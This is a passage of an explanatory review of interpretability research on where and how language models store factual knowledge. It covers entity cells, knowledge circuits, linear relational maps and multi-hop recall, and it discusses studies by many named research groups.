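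That hypothesis predicts that the layers work in parallel, without needing each other's outputs, but performance dropped when the Google DeepMind team cut the connections between MLP layers, especially those from layer 2. The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete, since recognising the name is the same job each time. The team tested this on nine facts about Michael Jordan by removing one neuron at a time. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another, except for two facts that were both years.

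A second hypothesis divided the work into two stages. The first layers would scramble each name into a unique code, and later layers would look up the code. Scrambling would help the model distinguish names that share parts, because a name's code would no longer be the sum of its parts. If a neuron's input were simply the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, a neuron that fired for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also have to fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs of names contain the same four parts and therefore have the same total.

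The strict form of this hypothesis predicts that a probe could not read the sport from the model until the lookup begins. But the probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced stronger outputs for known names than for invented combinations, which pure scrambling would not do. The early layers did break up much of the additive structure, so a weaker version of the hypothesis may be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

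The clearest component was a neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", and it was only one of many contributors. The team concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the lookup. There may be little to explain beyond the lookup table, because knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear.

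### Answers that add up

The last step, in which attention heads use the relation to select which attribute to extract, is also more complicated than the three-step account suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that many heads in Pythia 2.8B write to the last position without using both the subject and the relation. The model outputs the right answer because several incomplete contributions all raise its score.

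They could measure these contributions separately because the residual stream is a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of each possible next token is also a sum, with one term for every attention head and MLP layer. A head's term can be split further into one part for each token the head took information from.

Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads draw almost entirely on the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw almost entirely on the words for the relation and raise the scores of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is. MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of countries in general. Of these three words, only "Italy" gets support from both the subject and the relation. A third group of heads draws on both parts of the prompt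 and raises the scores of both sets of words.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a small calculation that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. The total starts at −1.5, increases by 1 if the number is divisible by 2, and increases by 1 if it is divisible by 3. It ends up positive only if both conditions hold, so the procedure identifies multiples of 6 without storing a list of them.

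The heads that draw on the subject often supply irrelevant information. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This helps explain why wrong but related words often rank high among a model's predictions. In the knockout experiments, cutting off the relation's tokens may lower the answer's probability because it removes the information about which attribute to extract. But it also removes the boost those tokens give to countries in general, which could also contribute to the drop.

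Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written set of prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in several other models, but in larger ones the heads that draw on the relation seemed to depend more on the subject, so the division may be less clear there.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Much of the evidence for the three-step account comes from ablation. Like activation patching, ablation can fail to show which layer looked up a fact, because the residual stream at any layer contains everything that earlier layers wrote. If a researcher replaces the vector at layer 20 and the answer disappears, layer 20 may have looked up the fact, or the vector may only have been carrying the result of a lookup at layer 12.

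Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, avoid this with a method called dynamic weight grafting. They start with two copies of a model, the original and one that they have fine-tuned (trained further) on new facts. As the model processes a prompt, they choose for each token position, and if they like for each component, which copy's weights to use:

θ_c(t) = original weights of component c if γ_c(t) = 0, fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1

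Here t is the token position and γ is the researcher's list of choices. The residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers, and a grafted layer adds whatever the fine-tuned model would compute from that stream. If the new fact appears in the answer only when certain fine-tuned weights are grafted in, those weights contribute something the original ones don't.

To create new facts, Nief and colleagues generated 1,000 records that paired real actors in made-up films, then turned them into just under 10,000 training texts. They fine-tuned four small models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma) and tested them by naming one actor and asking for the co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely.

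Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Using them everywhere else gave close to zero. The facts therefore enter the calculation at the name, at the last token, or at both.

Fine-tuned weights at either place alone were sometimes enough. With them only at the last token, Gemma reached 53%, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. The original model had processed the actor's name in that test and had not been trained on the invented film, so the vector at the name can't have contained the fact. The later layers must have recalled it at the last token. With fine-tuned weights only at the name, GPT-2 XL reached 28%, which shows that enrichment can work with the original model's general ability to extract an answer. Recall at the last token was much stronger in Gemma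 and Llama 3 than in the two older models, so an account based mainly on GPT-2 probably understates it.

Nief and colleagues then looked for the components behind this late recall. A model trained only on sentences that name actor A before actor B usually can't supply A when given B, so they copied weights from a model trained on both orders into a model trained on one. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the missing ability came with the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model, together with the matrices that project the attention heads' results into the residual stream. MLP layers at the last token thus matter more here than in the work of Geva and colleagues. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage that ablation does. The kind of fact may matter too, since a model might store facts learned in brief fine-tuning differently from those it met throughout its original training.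 Gentler fine-tuning produced the same pattern, but each path was weaker on its own.

### Knowledge circuits

With so many parts involved, some researchers look for the whole set of connections behind an answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, treat the model as a network. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge joins two nodes if the later one receives what the earlier one wrote. They go through the edges one by one, set what each carries to zero, and compute

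S(e) = log P(answer, current network) − log P(answer, network without edge e)

If the score is below a chosen threshold, they delete the edge for good. The network that remains at the end is the knowledge circuit.

Yao and colleagues built circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge, including countries' languages and the colours of fruit, in GPT-2 Medium, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. The circuits contained less than 10% of the original network but kept over 70% of its performance. The full model had the right answer among its top ten tokens for an average of 98% of the facts used to build the circuits, and the circuits alone did so for 73%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on facts held back for testing.

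Performance varied widely between circuits. The circuit for countries' languages kept all of the model's performance on the facts used to build it, while the one for fruit colours kept 20%. On the held-back facts, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%, but for languages the circuit scored 75% and the full model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components normally add noise that hides the right answer. The top-ten measure may also overstate the circuits' performance, because a circuit that just promoted the names of common languages would often pass.

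The circuit for "The official language of France is" combines several of the mechanisms already described. One head in layer 14 draws on the relation and promotes words such as "language". Another head in the same layer draws on "France", and its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines these and other contributions, which makes "French" the top candidate, and later heads raise its probability. "French" had been rising in rank since the early layers, which suggests that the model builds up the answer gradually more than it extracts it at a single point.

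The nodes of a knowledge circuit are pieces of the model, and an edge means that one piece uses another's output. The circuit doesn't map what the model knows the way a knowledge graph would, with one node for France, another for French, and a link between them meaning "official language". Yao and colleagues built a single circuit of 329 edges for all their country-and-language facts, so the same edge can carry "French" in one prompt and "German" in the next.

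## Is a fact held in one place or spread across the model?

A knowledge circuit uses the same connections for many facts, so it's hard to say that any one fact has its own place. Evidence published in 2026 is mixed. In one study, a single neuron seems to control much of what a model can recall about a person. In another, recalling one fact takes several layers, and in a third, it relies on different neurons for different kinds of question.

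Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "spread", both of which can apply to the same model. Several parts may each do some of the work of recalling a fact, so that damaging any one of them loses the answer. Or several parts may each be able to supply the answer alone, so that damaging one has little effect.

### Entity cells

The best evidence for compact storage concerns whole entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or work regardless of what the prompt says about it. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

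To find the cell for Barack Obama, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are very active on almost any text, so the researchers rescaled each activation a:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean activation and standard deviation on 399 general prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

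S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

This time the mean and standard deviation cover only the prompts about Obama. A neuron whose z averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 10 scores 10. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 well-known entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. The search covered every layer, but the score may favour early layers. By then, attention has had fewer layers in which to mix words like "origin" into the vector at the name, so activations vary less from prompt to prompt.

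A stable response doesn't show that the model uses the neuron, so the researchers suppressed it. They multiplied the activation of the Obama cell by −3 and measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal recall and 0 is its recall for an unfamiliar name. Recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test.

However, multiplying by −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it would normally add, rather than just switching it off. This could obscure information about Obama from other neurons. The test shows that the neuron strongly and selectively influences recall, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall.

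The second test was to activate the cell when the entity was missing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and set the chosen cell to a high value. They used the 131 cells that had passed the first test and the 109 questions about those cells' entities that the model could already answer. With the right cell, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens for 63.3% of the questions. With a cell belonging to another entity, or with the average vector alone, the figure was 1.8%. Activating several cells instead of one helped with only one more entity.

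That is a large effect for a single neuron, although the researchers chose the injection strength separately for each entity, which makes success more likely than one fixed setting would. The average vector also contributes to the effect, since it may already give later layers the information that X is something well known, so the neuron only has to specify which well-known thing it is.

The effects were weaker in the other six models. The chat-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B came close, with the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. But in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 40 cells in each model passed the suppression test, and injection worked for 5 of the 40. The best result outside the Qwen family was 23 out of 37, in OLMo-7B.

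It is also unclear how closely a cell corresponds to one entity. The top cell for "Barack Obama" stayed the same for most misspellings of the name, and the top cell for Paris stayed the same in several languages, so these cells can't simply be detecting one string of letters. But Madrid shares its cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded the activations at that word. These cells may therefore respond to a word or a cluster of related things more than to an individual entity.

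### Paths through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines how many layers must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. One of the prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

They first looked for the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. They copied the vector at the name after a given layer into all later layers, so that it could no longer change. The search ended at the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

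The researchers then tested which of the layers up to that point mattered. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates's name, for which the answer is "English". Then they let only some layers process the vector for Merkel and filled the layers in between with activations from the Gates run. If the model still output "German", the filled layers weren't necessary. By skipping as many layers as possible at each step, they arrived at a minimal path, a set of layers in which none could be removed without losing the answer.

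For 2,000 facts in each model, minimal paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B. These figures count the name's initial vector as a step, so the name passed through about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Most paths in Qwen (78.6%) skipped at least one layer, but only 33.1% of those in Llama did, so most of Llama's paths used its first few layers in order.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge across multiple layers. The paths do rule out the possibility that one layer alone turns a name into an answer. But a path includes every layer that has to act, and some of these may only prepare the name for a lookup, as the first two layers of Pythia 2.8B do, or convert the result into a usable form. A path of five layers could therefore include several that hold nothing about Merkel's language.

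A follow-up test gives better evidence that the work is divided. The researchers put the finished vector into all the later layers but filled the earlier ones with activations from the other person's run. Llama then gave the wrong answer for 44.5% of facts, and Qwen for 56.05%. For these facts, the model needed both the finished vector and the intermediate versions that the path had produced.

Hochman and colleagues looked for duplicates by continuing the search past the normal endpoint. They found an alternative path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternatives were longer, at 9.47 and 10.47 steps on average, and ended around layers 14 and 18 instead of layers 5 and 8. In about a third of cases, the early part of one path also worked when joined to the later part of the other.

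The 80% figure doesn't mean that most facts have two independent copies, because an alternative path only had to differ from the first one. Hochman and colleagues found the deeper paths only by intervening, and they caution that a model may never use them in a normal run and that they could be leftovers from training. The backup effects that McGrath and colleagues observed make it plausible that some of these paths come into use after damage. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that an edit can work at any step a path needs, which might help explain why the best place to edit a fact often differs from the place that tracing picks out.

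### The same fact in different question formats

A knowledge base answers every query about France's capital from a single entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a language model works this way by asking about the same facts in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements.

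They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from early in its training to the finished model. If every format draws on one store, a fact that the model has learned in one format should be available in any other format it can handle. In symbols,

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the point in training at which the model first reliably gives fact f in format t, E(f, other) is the earliest point at which it does so in any other format, and E(t) is the point at which it becomes competent in format t. Of 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format that could test this rule, 47.9% broke it. In a model with 32 billion parameters the figure was 50.3%.

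Some of these failures probably have a simpler explanation than separate stores. Elhelo and colleagues counted the model as competent in a format once it reliably gave a quarter of the facts in it, so the model could miss a fact because it had not fully learned the format. Some formats also require more knowledge than others. A vague association between France and Paris may be enough to choose Paris over Hanoi, but not to produce the name unprompted. Facts the model had learned in multiple choice carried over to formats other than true-or-false statements only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it had learned by producing the answer.

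Elhelo and colleagues therefore also examined trained models. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask to select attention heads and MLP neurons. The selected components had to be necessary and sufficient for that fact in that format, but unnecessary for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format.

The masks worked on questions that the training hadn't used. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on questions about those languages by 29% to 89%, depending on the question format, and accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. So a model could lose the ability to answer an open question about a country's language and still pick the language from a list. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

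### What the masks can prove

Training masks to be specific may create some of the separation between them. In the main experiment, Elhelo and colleagues excluded components already selected for one format when training the mask for the next, so the masks couldn't overlap. When they retrained the masks without this rule, the average overlap between formats was still only 0.05 for neurons, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Random sets from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004. The ban on overlap was therefore not the main cause of the separation.

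The requirement to spare other formats is a more serious concern. Suppose ten neurons support "French" in every format, and each format has another five of its own. Removing a format's own five might be enough to make the model answer wrongly in that format. Training would then select only those five, because removing the shared ten would damage the other formats and incur a penalty. The mask would find real format-specific components but miss most of what supports the fact.

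Elhelo and colleagues argue against one version of a shared store, in which each format has its own components that read from the store. Under that version, damaging a format's reading components should affect every fact in that format, and damaging a fact in the store should affect that fact in every format. The masks had neither effect, which rules out a strict division between storage and reading but not the mixed arrangement with ten shared neurons.

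The masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained barely overlapped from one run to the next, even though the facts and questions were the same. Their models and units were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but two masks for one fact in one format might also have little in common. If so, a low overlap between formats would be stronger evidence of duplication than of a difference between formats. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many sets of components can support a fact within a single format.

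More convincing evidence comes from a test for which they hadn't trained the masks, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly but only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they also removed the components of whichever other format did the most harm, which cut accuracy by at most 8% with direct answers and by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Written reasoning seems to let the model reach a fact through components it mainly uses for other formats, which makes it harder to dismiss those components as products of the search.

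### Different wordings, different neurons

A change of wording is smaller than a change of format, but it can still change which neurons a search finds. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for the knowledge neurons behind differently worded questions about the same fact and measured how well the results agreed:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

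A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 had average scores below 0.2. Dai and colleagues' short lists could not show this variation because they left out neurons that turned up for only a few wordings.

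Chen and colleagues propose that these neurons belong to a query more than to a fact, and that attention selects which of them respond. They call this query localisation. An unreliable search that picks up different weak contributors each time could also produce such results, so they tested the effect of erasing the neurons. In Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had an effect of 0.04 on its other wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a consistent fact, the effect was 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

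The difference between 0.04 and 0.30 suggests that the variation is real. But the neurons fall far short of fully explaining where the facts are, because erasure scored only about 0.3 even on the wording used to find those neurons.

These results are compatible with stable entity cells. Yona and colleagues varied the spelling or language of a name and found the same cell, whereas Chen and colleagues varied the question around the name. A model could recognise a name with the same neuron every time and then use different neurons to answer different questions about it.

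### Neurons or learned features

How compact a fact looks also depends on the unit researchers count. Many have avoided using single neurons as the unit because a neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. To separate these combinations, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns, known as features, and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them.

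*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the query localisation work, compared neurons with features in a study of facts in two Gemma-2 models. Removing the most active feature cut the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. Features were also easier to understand, judging by how well another language model could predict when they would be active.

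The comparison favours features, though, because the most effective ones came from the residual stream after an MLP layer. The stream contains everything that earlier layers have written to it, while a neuron can affect the answer only through its own contribution. A feature may also combine small amounts of activity in thousands of neurons. So a fact that depends on one feature is compact in the activations, but the parameters that produce those activations could be anywhere in the preceding layers.

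In 2026 several researchers argued for a return to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that explaining a model's behaviour took no more neurons than features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

In October, the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes a more sweeping claim. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. For example, he says that a famous image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects pointed shapes rather than mixing two unrelated concepts. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI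 models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also re-examined 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues first traced facts. He found one main meaning in about 70% of them, whereas his earlier project had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Many more neurons will count as having one meaning if the definition allows "pointed shapes" as a single meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, sorts each neuron's behaviour into modes. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

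Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a single fact may still be spread across many of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

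One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is easy to describe, but the neuron isn't specific to either fact. The model uses it for both, along with other neurons that contribute other related concepts.

### A compact way into scattered content

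An entity cell can have a large effect without containing the facts it helps the model recall. Yona and colleagues take this view, describing the cells as controlling access to circuits spread through the model.

The key-value picture of MLP layers shows how this could work. When Obama's name appears, his cell in layer 2 adds its value vector to the residual stream. Neurons in later layers have keys that partly match this vector. One might add information about Hawaii, where he was born, another might add information about the presidency, and several might each make "Michelle" slightly more likely. If the cell's output is reversed, few of those keys still match, and the model loses all of these facts together. If the cell is activated at "X", the later neurons respond as though the name were there. Both main experiments would therefore give the same results even if the cell held no information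 about Obama's birthplace or marriage.

This would also explain why the findings differ in depth. The cells are mostly in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, while the minimal paths in the newer Qwen3 8B continue to about layer 8 and need several layers along the way. The neurons that vary with wording and format could then select and combine what the model has retrieved about the name.

The account fits some models better than others. When the Google DeepMind team removed neurons from Pythia 2.8B, different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. This is expected if those neurons hold pieces of content, but a neuron that gives access to Jordan should matter for every fact about him. Pythia may have no such neuron, or removing one may be too mild a test to reveal it. A more direct test in Qwen2.5-7B would be to activate the Obama cell and then disable later neurons in small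 groups. If the content is spread out, disabling different groups should remove his birthplace and his wife's name.

If the cell only gives the model access to facts stored elsewhere, it affects only answers to questions that name Obama. A question about Michelle Obama's husband starts from a different name, so the model might answer it without using that cell.

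## Are facts linked inside a model as they are in a knowledge graph?

In a knowledge graph, one link labelled "spouse" joins Barack Obama to Michelle Obama, and a program can follow it from either end. The program can also follow several links in a row, going from Michelle to Barack to Hawaii to find where Michelle's husband was born. If it reaches Barack by another route, it uses the same link to Hawaii to find his birthplace.

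People who compare language models to knowledge graphs may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a researcher can ask a model many questions and write down its answers as a graph. A stronger claim is that something in the model's activations corresponds to the nodes and labelled links of a graph. The strongest is that the model answers a question that needs two facts by going from one entity to the next, as a program does in a graph. The first claim could be true of a model even if the other two were false, for instance if the model looked up every answer separately.

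### Writing the answers down as a graph

The claim about answers goes back at least to 2019, when Petroni and colleagues published *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Hernandez and colleagues cite it among several works that extract a model's knowledge in the most direct way, by questioning the model. A researcher can then add each answer to a graph as a triplet. But the same procedure works on a person or a search engine, so it doesn't show how the model stores the facts.

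Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, looked for something less trivial. They started from five existing knowledge graphs and asked whether a model that knows a lot about one entity also tends to know a lot about its neighbours. They turned each triplet into a sentence and asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whether it was true. An entity's score is the share of its triplets that the model accepts:

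K(v) = (triplets about v that the model accepts) / (all triplets about v)

They then measured homophily, the similarity between an entity's score and the scores of its neighbours:

H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u

In an invented example, France scores 0.9 and its two neighbours score 0.8 and 0.6. The differences, 0.1 and 0.3, average 0.2, so France's homophily is 0.8. In the experiments, average homophily was above 0.5 for all the models and graphs, and the values for individual entities peaked at around 0.8.

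Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because homophily would be about 0.5 or higher even if the scores had nothing to do with the graph. Suppose someone shuffled the scores at random among the entities. Neighbours would differ most if half the entities scored 0 and the other half scored 1, and even then about half of neighbouring pairs would match. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, homophily would be about 0.67. It would be higher still in the graphs built from Wikipedia facts, where most entities score 1. The triplet that connects two neighbours also counts towards both of their scores. The main results include no comparison with shuffled scores.

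Sahu and colleagues ran a second test that gives better evidence. They trained small networks to predict an entity's score, with or without information about its neighbours. Without that information, the predictions were 70% to 86% accurate, where 100% means no error. Adding it raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points. Some clustering is therefore real, but information about neighbours improves the prediction only a little.

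The likely cause is the training text. Models generally had more knowledge of entities with many links in these graphs, and Sahu and colleagues suggest that such entities also appear more often in the training text. Text about one entity often mentions its neighbours too, so a model would learn about them together regardless of how it stored the facts.

The clustering still has a practical use. The researchers fine-tuned three other models on facts about the entities they predicted the model knew least about, and average accuracy rose from 50% to 69%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen facts raised it to 62%. The selected facts did better in 12 of 15 comparisons.

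### Relations as linear maps

The claim about representations needs evidence from the activations. Hernandez and colleagues looked for it in the step from a subject to an object. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model reads its answer. Their hypothesis was that each relation has its own matrix W and vector b such that

o ≈ Ws + b

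For the relation "plays the instrument", the same W and b should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Together, W and b would then resemble a link label in a knowledge graph, since they could be applied to any suitable subject.

The model computes o from s through many highly nonlinear layers. To approximate them, the researchers calculated a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes per small change in each number in s. They averaged the Jacobians of eight example facts to get W, and averaged o − Ws over the same facts to get b. This W made the changes in o too small, so they multiplied it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J). They did no further training, which reduces the risk that the facts the map produces came from the examples instead of the model.

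Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps for 47 relations on subjects they had not used to calculate the maps. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. The maps failed badly for some other relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map matched its answer more than 6% of the time. The clearest failures were relations whose objects are people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible names.

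The maps also work in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers calculated which change to his vector would move the map's output from "trumpet" to "guitar":

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here o′ is the final vector for Cat Stevens, and the experiments used an approximate inverse of W. Adding Δs to the vector for Miles Davis changed the model's own answer. For several relations, such edits worked about as well as inserting the other subject's entire vector. So the model must be using the information that the map extracts, which a probe alone could not establish.

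A model can also retain the correct information when it answers wrongly. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. GPT-J almost always repeated the false answer. But when they applied the relation's linear map to the vector at the subject's last mention, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases.

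### How far a linear map resembles a link

A knowledge graph stores the fact that Paris is France's capital only in the link between the two nodes. A linear map from countries to capitals uses the same W and b for every country, so the information that makes the answer Paris rather than Rome must already be in the vector for France. Earlier layers put it there when they enriched the subject. Applying the map is therefore more like reading a field in France's record than following a link to another record.

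*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this reading. In OLMo-3-7B, linear maps matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. The researchers tried to predict such differences without using the relation. They calculated Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled in with other entities of the same type, and applied them to the subject's vector. This produced a ranking of what the model associates with the subject before any question about a capital or a father.

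The researchers then checked how highly this ranking placed the model's answer to the actual question. Over 28 relations, the answer's placement had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear maps worked. A relation tends to be linear when its object is already prominent in the subject's vector, as Paris is for France. This is less likely for a person's father, since most people are not known for their fathers.

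Some relations did better than this predicts because their answers are easy to guess. A linear map from first names to genders has only two possible answers. The tests also count only the first token of an answer. For the universities that people attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well without identifying the university.

Other signs of graph structure in the activations are weaker. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, studied categories of animals, trees and food in six models. They patched the vector for one noun into a sentence about another, for example "bagel" into a sentence about the colour of a cherry, and measured in which layers this raised the score of "brown". Narrower concepts took effect in earlier layers than broader ones in 61% to 78% of cases. This moderate tendency doesn't show that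 the model links a narrower concept to a broader one, such as bagel to bread.

In *Unveiling LLMs*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) drew a graph for each layer of Llama 2. They inserted the activations for claims, including one about Charlemagne's coronation, into a second prompt, and the model turned them into statements such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25). But the second prompt told the model to write in this format and gave examples, so any activations the model could describe would have come out as a graph. The shape of the graph also depended partly on the instructions, since asking for plain triplets instead produced more isolated facts.

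### Links between facts in a prompt

The best evidence of graph-like representations comes from facts stated in the prompt. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked how Alice and Carol are related. Their 14 settings also included age comparisons and biological interaction networks. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when the names were random three-letter strings. The models could not have learned about these families in training, so the relations existed only in the activations.

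Qin and colleagues tested how the models represented family relations by copying activations from one prompt into another. One prompt described Alice, Beth and Carol, and the other described Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same arrangement. They replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. If the model stores a relation as a tag on a person, Eve's vectors should carry the tag "has mother Daisy". Instead, the models treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, which suggests that the models represent the arrangement separately from the names and then attach names to places in it.

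Another experiment tested whether the models store each link separately or work out everybody's position as they read. Qin and colleagues used a second prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother instead of her daughter, while Carol was still Beth's daughter. They replaced the original prompt's activations for the statement about Carol with those from the second prompt. If those activations recorded Carol's position relative to Alice, the model should have treated her as Alice's sister, but it usually still treated her as Alice's granddaughter. The models apparently kept the two links separate and combined them only when asked the question. In some cases, mainly in family trees, the answers shifted towards those for the second prompt.

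Even these representations differ from an ordinary graph. Qin and colleagues changed a few of the vectors that lead from Alice's place in the family to her name. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. In a knowledge graph, the same link would be used to answer both questions, so changing it could not produce this contradiction.

These results support the claim about representations, and to some extent the claim about computation, but only for relations stated in the prompt. For facts learned in training, the evidence on enrichment fits better with tags, which the experiment ruled out for relations in the prompt. A model may well use links for family relationships it has just read about and tags for facts it learned in training, such as the capital of France.

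### From Dallas to Austin

The claim about computation is easiest to test with a question that leaves out an intermediate step. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" leaves out Texas, the bridge entity between Dallas and Austin. A model could answer by identifying Texas and then its capital, or by using a learned association directly between Dallas and Austin.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes this prompt. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers that uses 30 million features instead of neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on the prompt and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Like a knowledge circuit, this graph maps a computation rather than facts.

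The main path to the answer runs as follows:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital of some kind.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The model uses the shortcut and the two-step path at the same time, so even in this example it does not depend entirely on going through Texas.

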